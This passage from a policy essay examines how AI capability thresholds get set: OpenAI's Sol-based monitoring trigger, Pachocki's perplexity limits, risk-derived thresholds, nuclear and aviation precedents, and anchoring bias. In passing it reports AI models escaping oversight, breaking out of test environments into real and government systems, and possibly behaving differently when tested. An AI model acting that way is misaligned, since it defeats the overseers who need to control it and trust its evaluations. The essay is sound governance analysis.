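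It may be impossible to attribute the framework to one cause. OpenAI cites both the breach and the Astra results in the first sentence of its August post, and adds that rapid progress in its internal research made the work more urgent. The company had a model at a level it had only imagined in 2023, and it also had to explain why nobody was watching the model that escaped. Each would have been true without the other. Axios reports that Anthropic also found evidence of its models breaching real systems, so other companies could provide a comparison. Revisions by a company that had a breach but no model newly at its highest level would help separate the two causes.

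### A threshold named after a model

"Sol capability" is an unusual threshold because OpenAI defined it by an existing product, GPT-5.6 Sol, without publishing a score or a list of tasks. It isn't clear whether a new model would meet the threshold if it were better than Sol at finding security flaws but worse at following long instructions.

The European Union also fitted its compute threshold to an existing model, GPT-4. But a compute threshold could miss a smaller, cheaper model that matched Sol, while OpenAI's threshold would still require monitoring for it.

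The rule requires monitoring only after someone at OpenAI recognises that a model is as capable as Sol, a weakness the breach should have made obvious. If the company underestimates another model, it could leave that one unmonitored too. Starting monitoring at a capability level well below Sol's would leave a margin for such mistakes, but it would cost more.

The choice of Sol combines the learning view and the copying view. The breach gave OpenAI a reason to monitor models below the Critical level, but it didn't determine exactly where the monitoring should start. A familiar model was a convenient place to draw the line. (OpenAI has not explained why it chose Sol, so this is an inference.)

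### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a threshold that several companies could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends that AI developers compare their models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and a lower value means better predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 80% in one case and 20% in the next. The values of −ln *p* are 0.22 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally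 likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which it kept out of their training. The German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) lists the results and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The last column converts each result into the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

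| Model | Log-perplexity | What came with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics | Over 45% |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | About 50% |

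The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" there, but does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. The window also contains the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), where perplexity is exactly 2. This may be a coincidence, but if the industry later adopts a perplexity of 2 as a limit, the limit will look like another round number.

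Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, but does not propose 0.68 or 0.70 as that limit. Developers would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

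The most memorable recent event in Pachocki's argument is a success. KIberblick describes how solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that safety work is unlikely to speed up as much. Such a vivid run of solved problems may make a sudden jump in AI research seem more likely than it is, but it is also direct evidence that a small drop in perplexity can accompany a large gain in ability, at least in mathematics.

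### Can companies compare their perplexity scores?

David Manheim objected on the day the proposal appeared. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's scores would be lower even if its models were no better.

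A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100 words equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 104 for each. One model splits the words into 130 tokens and scores 104/130, or 0.80. The other splits them into 160 tokens and scores 104/160, or 0.65. The second model is already past Pachocki's window, and the first is far from it.

Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens would easily solve this particular problem. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepted that the wording left room for an adjustment, but he objected that a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a rule must change to be fair to them.

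Developers would also need a shared text for the test. Other companies can't measure their models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI gives it to them, and a model that had already trained on the text would have an unfair advantage. OpenAI's own trend may not be fully consistent either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way the trend was measured partly explained its shape. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out.

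Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. It measures pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, developers could have built reasoning models like today's without crossing it.

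*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower (better) perplexity. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. A cautious model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets nine right, with a log-perplexity of 0.55. A confident model gives the correct answer 99% on eight questions and 10% on the other two, so it gets only eight right, but its log-perplexity is 0.47.

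Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, worried that a company could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Manheim thought this would be harder than manipulating most other measures, though easy for a company willing to sabotage its score on a known dataset. They agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough. Stein-Perlman preferred to limit companies' compute, partly because researchers could keep discovering better training methods while their models stayed under a perplexity limit.

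Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws, because it stays the same when researchers find a way to pretrain an equally good model with less compute. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who for this reason considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called it a natural measure to track.

Nobody yet knows which score would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki could match scores to abilities only after the models existed. Perplexity also has a minimum, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and nobody knows how close current models are to that minimum. Near it, a tiny change in perplexity could correspond to a large change in ability.

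OpenAI has continued to argue for shared limits without choosing a number. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later post by Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and OpenAI, which calls for a series of limits that developers may pass only with adequate safeguards. For now, 0.68 to 0.70 is the most prominent figure in the discussion. If negotiators start by asking whether the first limit should be higher or lower than that, the latest trend in one company's models could become an anchor for the whole industry.

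## Ways to set a threshold that do not depend on the latest case

Koessler and colleagues propose starting from the amount of risk a society will accept and working backwards to the capabilities a model can be allowed to have. A committee that does this doesn't have to start from an incident, an older law or the newest model.

Once a regulator or company has set a risk threshold, analysts build a risk model, which maps the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. They set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. They can also use the risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

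In standard risk management, organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse particular risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A later incident should then change the estimate of the risk but not the limit.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model, or other defences may stop them. A vivid case can lead to the same mistake, since it proves that something can happen without showing how often it will. A risk threshold also lets officials hold different dangers to one standard. If they write separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, they could accept ten times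 as much risk from one as from the other without noticing.

### Where older industries got their limits

In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Many industries that use two limits like these require companies whose risk falls between them to make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An operator would probably have to pay £10 million for an upgrade that prevents £8 million of harm, but not £500 million. Critics call this principle vague and say it can stifle innovation, but it makes regulation less sensitive to a single accident. If an accident doubles a plant's estimated risk from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000, the plant stays between the two limits and its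 operator reconsiders possible improvements. With a single limit of 1 in 150,000, the same accident would have made the plant illegal.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based the limit in its 1986 safety goals on the risks of ordinary life. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in an accident. Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit comes to about 1 in 2 million. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the Commission to write the goals, and the final version came out a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. But the 0.1% figure didn't come from either accident, and the Commission had spent years consulting on the goals and trying them out.

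Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came from a long accident record. According to the European guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one in 10 million equally among them, which gives one in a billion each. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary, but one more crash would hardly have changed the accident rate used in the calculation, because that rate was based on so many earlier crashes.

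AI regulators have no such record. They could copy the nuclear approach and compare AI with risks people already live with, but they would still have to choose their own equivalent of 0.1%.

### How one case changes the answer

Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. Its analysts assume that people will make 50 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without help from AI. Without AI, the yearly risk is therefore about 50/100,000, or 1 in 2,000. To keep the risk within the government's limit, AI must not more than double the success rate.

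To turn this into a capability threshold, the analysts break an attack into stages. They estimate that 1 in 10 attackers would get the materials, 1 in 100 of those would produce a working weapon, and 1 in 100 of those would release it effectively, so 1 in 100,000 attackers would succeed. A model that helps only with production needs extra safeguards if it raises the success rate at that stage from 1 in 100 to more than 2 in 100.

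Now a failed attack leads the news for weeks, and the analysts raise their assumption to 100 attempts a year. The starting risk becomes 1 in 1,000, which is the whole of the limit, so AI may not increase the success rate at all. In general, AI may multiply the success rate by the limit divided by the starting risk, and the case could have changed any part of that calculation:

| Reaction to the case | Accepted yearly risk | Attempts a year | Success rate without AI | AI may multiply the success rate by |
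|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Analysts expect more attempts | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 (no increase) |
| Analysts think attackers are more skilled | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 (no increase) |
| Officials accept less risk | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 (no increase) |

The last three rows lead to the same rule for different reasons. More attempts and more skilled attackers are factual claims, so people can ask for evidence of them. Accepting less risk is a change in what the government wants, and evidence about attackers can't settle whether that change is right. If officials had only written a stricter capability threshold after the attack, nobody could have told which of these reasons was behind it.

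The method shows where the latest case affects the estimate, though it doesn't remove that effect. If police had recorded 500 attempts over ten years, one more would make it 501, which is no reason to double the yearly figure. Doubling it would make sense if investigators found that about half of all attempts had gone unnoticed.

The effect of a case also depends on whether officials limit the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues give an example of the second kind. If the government had let AI add 1 in 2,000 to the yearly risk, the result with 50 attempts would be the same as before. With 100 attempts, AI could still raise the success rate by 50%, so the case would tighten the rule without turning it into a ban. Either way, analysts have to consider whether AI also leads more people to try. A model that raises the number of attempts by 40% and the success rate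 by 50% multiplies the risk by 2.1, which is over the original limit.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The weakness is that somebody has to supply the numbers, and an honest analyst might be unable to rule out either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000 as the true success rate without AI. If it is 1 in a million, AI could multiply it by 20 before reaching the limit. If it is 1 in 10,000, the starting risk is already five times the limit, and the government has a problem that has little to do with AI.

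Testing the model would also be hard. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% success rate from a 2% one, researchers would need about 2,300 people with the model's help and 2,300 without, all trying to do something like producing a weapon. In practice, they would test easier, harmless tasks and guess how the results carry over.

Because of this weakness, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without strictly determining them, and want companies to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Companies would then rely less on calculating risk, but they would still have to measure capabilities. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, criticised relying on such measurements in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*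 (2024). They argue that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't show that it has no more than that, because better prompting or tools may bring out abilities the testers missed. A company would have to rule out such missed abilities to prove that its model is below a threshold.

Companies can reverse the burden of proof, as OpenAI did when it began treating new models as possibly High in cybersecurity without waiting for a demonstration. But if no test can rule an ability out, every new model will need the safeguards and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. Companies can also set the threshold well below the dangerous level, which protects against moderate errors in testing but not very large ones.

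Barnett and Thiergart's criticism is harder to answer for AI systems that act on their own. The worked example relied on a rate of human attempts and a rate of success, and there is at least some historical data on both. There is no comparable rate for a model trying to escape its developer's control, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

Analysts can also leave out whole routes to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating the misuse of advanced AI as immature, and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Koessler and colleagues suggest beginning with a small number of key scenarios, since a complete list is extremely difficult. This is sensible, but it leaves an opening for vivid cases, because the scenarios that seem most important may be the ones that were recently in the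 news. If the scenarios on the list account for only a tenth of the danger, a model could meet the limit on paper while the real risk is ten times higher. (This is an inference. Neither paper tests how analysts choose scenarios.)

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Even with perfect estimates, officials would still have to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. They have to weigh possible harms against benefits such as new medicines, and decide how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be when they are unsure about all of this. They also have to consider fairness. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

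Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices, though they encourage companies to start experimenting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Its summary also mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Recent incidents are therefore part of its case for acting, but parliament would still have to decide which risks are acceptable, and no incident can settle that.

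The choice is political, but this is a weak objection to the method because every threshold involves such a choice. A law that applies from 50 deaths also reflects a view of how much harm is tolerable, but without specifying an acceptable probability of that harm. An explicit probability may be harder to defend in public. A minister who announces that the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would probably face criticism, and may prefer a vaguer word like "significant".

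An explicit limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. In the worked example, a developer who persuades the regulator that there are only 25 attempts a year, instead of 50, could quadruple the success rate and stay within the limit, instead of only doubling it. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the main objections to explicit limits, but they also argue that limits fixed in advance make it harder to excuse a risk afterwards. The incentive works against this benefit, which is a good reason for somebody other than the developer to choose the assumptions.

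A precise figure can also make people feel safer than they are. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would not have stopped the flights if NASA had compared it with the managers' figure. Requiring NASA to publish both figures might have helped, because anyone could then have asked why they differed by a factor of 1,000.

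### Techniques for resisting an anchor

Whichever method a committee uses, its members will see numbers from incidents, drafts and lobbyists. Psychologists have tested several ways of reducing the influence of such numbers, but have seldom tested them on experts.

The best-known technique is to consider the opposite, which means thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a figure of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,050 marks, but by only about 350 marks when the researchers first asked what could be said against the figure. There were only about 15 people in each condition, so the true reduction could be quite different.

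A committee could use this technique with little effort. Before deciding whether a harm threshold should be above or below the $1.4 billion lost at the invented ports, it could ask one member to explain why $1.4 billion is a poor guide. The member should give reasons why the figure could be too high and why it could be too low, because hearing only that it is too high could push everyone towards a number that is too low.

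Training may also help. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback on their biases. Across two experiments, one of which covered anchoring, the game reduced bias by about 32% immediately and 24% at least two months later. An instructional video reduced it by about 19% both times. The participants were not risk specialists, and the figures combine anchoring with other biases. Even so, the results are more encouraging than those of Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose written explanation of how publicity misleads people made almost no difference, perhaps because it lacked practice with feedback.

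Committees could also ask members to write down an estimate before they see anybody else's. This protects the final answer less than one might hope. *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Bailey et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people who had already made an estimate moved it about 39% of the way towards somebody else's, which is close to the anchoring indices of estate agents and lawyers. However, most of the participants were not experts in what they were judging, and following advice is often wise. Writing first is still useful because it preserves the original estimates. If nine members privately choose thresholds between $100 million and $600 million, hear about a $1.4 billion accident and then all choose $900 million, they can see that their thresholds changed and discuss whether they should have.

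A reference class is a set of similar past cases that gives a starting rate before anyone considers the details of the present case. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a short course that taught people to use reference classes, along with other forecasting habits. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in tournaments on world events held over four years. The forecasters were volunteers rather than officials, and the experiment can't isolate how much of the improvement came from reference classes. For AI, much of the difficulty is in choosing the class. Somebody who compares AI accidents with ordinary software failures will start from a much lower rate of deaths than somebody who compares them with accidents at chemical plants. A committee could choose the class before looking at the latest incident, or calculate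 the rate for several classes and report them all.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether fixing review dates in advance reduces overreaction to incidents. The main argument for fixing them is that a scheduled review is less likely to come right after an incident. If notable AI incidents happen at random about every two months, a review on a date chosen a year ahead has about a one in five chance of falling in the two weeks after one. A review that officials call because of an incident nearly always takes place while people are still thinking about that incident. A scheduled review also makes people look at the older record, including incidents that the public has forgotten, as homeowners seem to forget floods.

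Changing a threshold only at scheduled reviews causes delay, which could be serious if an incident reveals a real gap. A regulator could adopt a temporary rule at once and let it expire at the next scheduled review unless the evidence supports keeping it. The yearly reviews in California's SB 53 could be used this way, though not for the law's harm figures.

### A proposal for AI hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and decide which safeguards each level requires. The agencies would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have to test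 them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal names no author, so it is difficult to judge how much political support it has.

The proposal also calls for a team of federal examiners inside the companies, similar to those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a model is still in development. This could partly answer the objection about low estimates, since a developer would no longer be the only one able to check its own numbers.

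The proposal uses nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as examples. The Department of Energy's categories depend on how far harm from an uncontrolled release could spread. Its experts start with a radiation dose and calculate how much of each material would put a facility in a given category. This is similar to deriving a capability threshold from acceptable risk, although it starts from the size of the harm rather than its probability. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, but no measurement of an AI model is as closely tied to the harm it could do. Biosafety levels are probably the closer comparison, because they depend more on expert judgement about how a germ spreads and whether there is a treatment.

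Testing the levels against real incidents could be valuable or could build the latest case into the rules, depending on how the agencies do it. If they adjust the levels until every famous incident rates as high-hazard, the scale will reflect which incidents made the news in 2026. The cyber levels would get most of the attention, because AI models have broken into real systems several times, while there may be hardly any incidents for testing the weapons levels.

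A better test would include models that caused no trouble. Suppose the agencies look at 20 models, four of which broke into outside systems. A scale that puts all 20 at the top level would catch those four but wouldn't distinguish them from the other 16. The agencies could also write the levels using only some of the incidents and keep the rest for the test, as statisticians do to avoid fitting a model too closely to the data. Near misses that never made the news would be particularly useful, if companies report them.

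Any such test also needs a right answer to compare with. Whether the Hugging Face break-in belonged at a middle or a high level depends on how much risk of something worse the government is willing to accept. The proposal includes stronger protections for riskier models but sets no limit on the probability or amount of harm. The agencies would have to set those limits within the same six months, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about seven years after Three Mile Island to finish its safety goals. With so little time, they might well use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.
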